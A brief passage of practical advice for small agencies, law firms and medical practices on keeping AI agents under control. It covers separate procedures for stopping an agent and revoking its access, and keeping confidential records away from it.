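Someone at the agency should also know how to shut the agent down. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A token may still work after the task has stopped, and work already under way may continue after someone revokes the credential. The agency can write down both procedures and the supplier's emergency contact in advance.

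A small law firm or medical practice has fewer safe options, because almost everything in its mailbox is confidential. It could still use an agent to research public information or draft general leaflets. For client or patient records, it would do well to follow the agencies' rule as written until an expert can help it set firmer limits.
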